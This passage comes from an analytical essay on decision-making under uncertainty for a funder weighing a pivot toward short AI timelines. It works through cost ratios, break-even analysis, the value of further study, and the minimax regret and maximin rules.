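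Large errors in the estimate matter, especially when the funder underestimates how bad a miss is. If it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad when a miss is really 5 times as bad, it does worse than if it always pivoted regardless of the evidence. If a miss were 50 times as bad and the funder assumed 5, its expected loss would be 2.66 units instead of 0.80. Overestimating is safer in this example because even an extreme overestimate would only make the funder always pivot, with an expected loss of at most 0.80 units.

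An accurate ratio matters more when the evidence is weak. With a d′ of 0.25, a funder that assumes a ratio of 2 instead of 5 goes from usually pivoting to almost never pivoting. This mistake adds 0.22 units to the expected loss, compared with 0.12 for a d′ of 1 and 0.05 for a d′ of 2. Because the expected payoff is flat near its maximum, misplacing the criterion by a moderate amount adds little loss, but when the evidence is weak, a moderate error in the ratio can misplace the criterion by several standard deviations.

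These losses are averages over the scores the funder might see. Once the funder has a particular score, a wrong ratio does harm only if it changes the decision.

### Finding the ratio that would change the decision

Break-even analysis starts from that fact. The funder finds the cost ratio at which it would change its mind, then judges only whether the true ratio is higher, rather than estimating it. The break-even ratio is (1 − p) / p, the same expression used to bound the cost ratios inferred from past decisions.

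After a score of 1, the funder's probability is 29% and the break-even ratio is 2.4. The funder should pivot if it is confident that a miss is more than 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm, and it doesn't need to know whether the true ratio is 4 or 40. At a probability of 60%, the break-even ratio is 0.67, so the funder should pivot even if a false alarm is somewhat worse than a miss.

A range of plausible ratios is therefore often enough. Suppose the funder's staff disagree about the ratio, but all their estimates fall between 3 and 12. Whoever is right, the funder should pivot if the probability is above 25% and stay if it is below 7.7%. The disagreement matters only if the probability is between those two figures. Ord's 10% is between them, so a funder that adopted it would have a reason to study its costs more closely.

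The funder can also calculate how much such a study could be worth. Suppose its probability is 29%, the false-alarm cost is 1, and the miss cost is equally likely to be 2 or 8. Using the average miss cost of 5, the funder should pivot. Learning that the true cost was 8 would not change that decision, but learning that it was 2 would lead the funder to stay and save it 0.12 units. Because the two costs are equally likely, the study is worth at most 0.06 units, and the funder should probably skip it if it would delay the decision.

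The same method works for any uncertain part of the losses. With a probability of 29% and a ratio of 5, pivoting has an expected advantage of 0.75 units before the funder counts any disruption that happens in both worlds. The funder can then ask its managers whether closing and reopening programmes would lose three-quarters as much as a false alarm. Managers are more likely to have a useful opinion about that than about the value of the future in 2045.

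### Deciding without a probability

People who will not put a probability on a short-timeline world could use the minimax regret rule, which chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what a decision-maker gets and what the best choice would have given them in the same world, so the funder's false-alarm and miss costs are already regrets.

Pivoting can cause a regret of 1 and staying a regret of 5, so the funder should pivot. If every dollar moved does the same amount of good, the funder can do better by moving only five-sixths of its budget, which limits its regret to 0.83 in either world.

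*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the rule to a developer that must decide what share of its computing power to spend on safety research before it knows how productive that research will be. The model has 13 possible states, including three that combine several kinds of bad news. For each share and state, it compares the probability of catastrophe with the lowest probability the developer could have achieved if it had known the state in advance. The recommended share is the one whose largest gap across the states is smallest.

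A cruder rule, maximin, chooses the option with the best worst outcome. According to *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems* (2023), a policymaker who uses maximin to choose between a new treatment and the status quo will keep the status quo regardless of the data. A funder using maximin would also ignore its data, but it would always pivot. A short-timeline world is worse whichever plan the funder chooses, so it would compare the plans only in that world, where pivoting does better.

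Minimax regret can take account of evidence. With a d′ of 1, the funder should set its criterion at −0.20, where its expected regret is 0.58 in both worlds, so its expected loss is the same whatever the true base rate. The criterion of 0.28 gives an expected loss of 0.55 if the base rate is 20%, but 0.78 if it is 50%. A funder that has no idea which base rate is right may accept an extra 0.03 units of loss at 20% to avoid the larger loss at 50%.

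The rule still requires the costs, and using it amounts to assuming a probability. A criterion of −0.20 is the best one for a base rate of 29%. If the miss cost rose from 5 to 20, the rule would give the criterion that is best for a base rate of 15%, although nothing about AI progress had changed. Without a score, a funder following the rule would pivot whenever a miss was worse than a false alarm, even if a short timeline meant automated research by next week. Anyone who rejects that result because automated research is too unlikely by next week is already using a probability, and could use break-even analysis instead.
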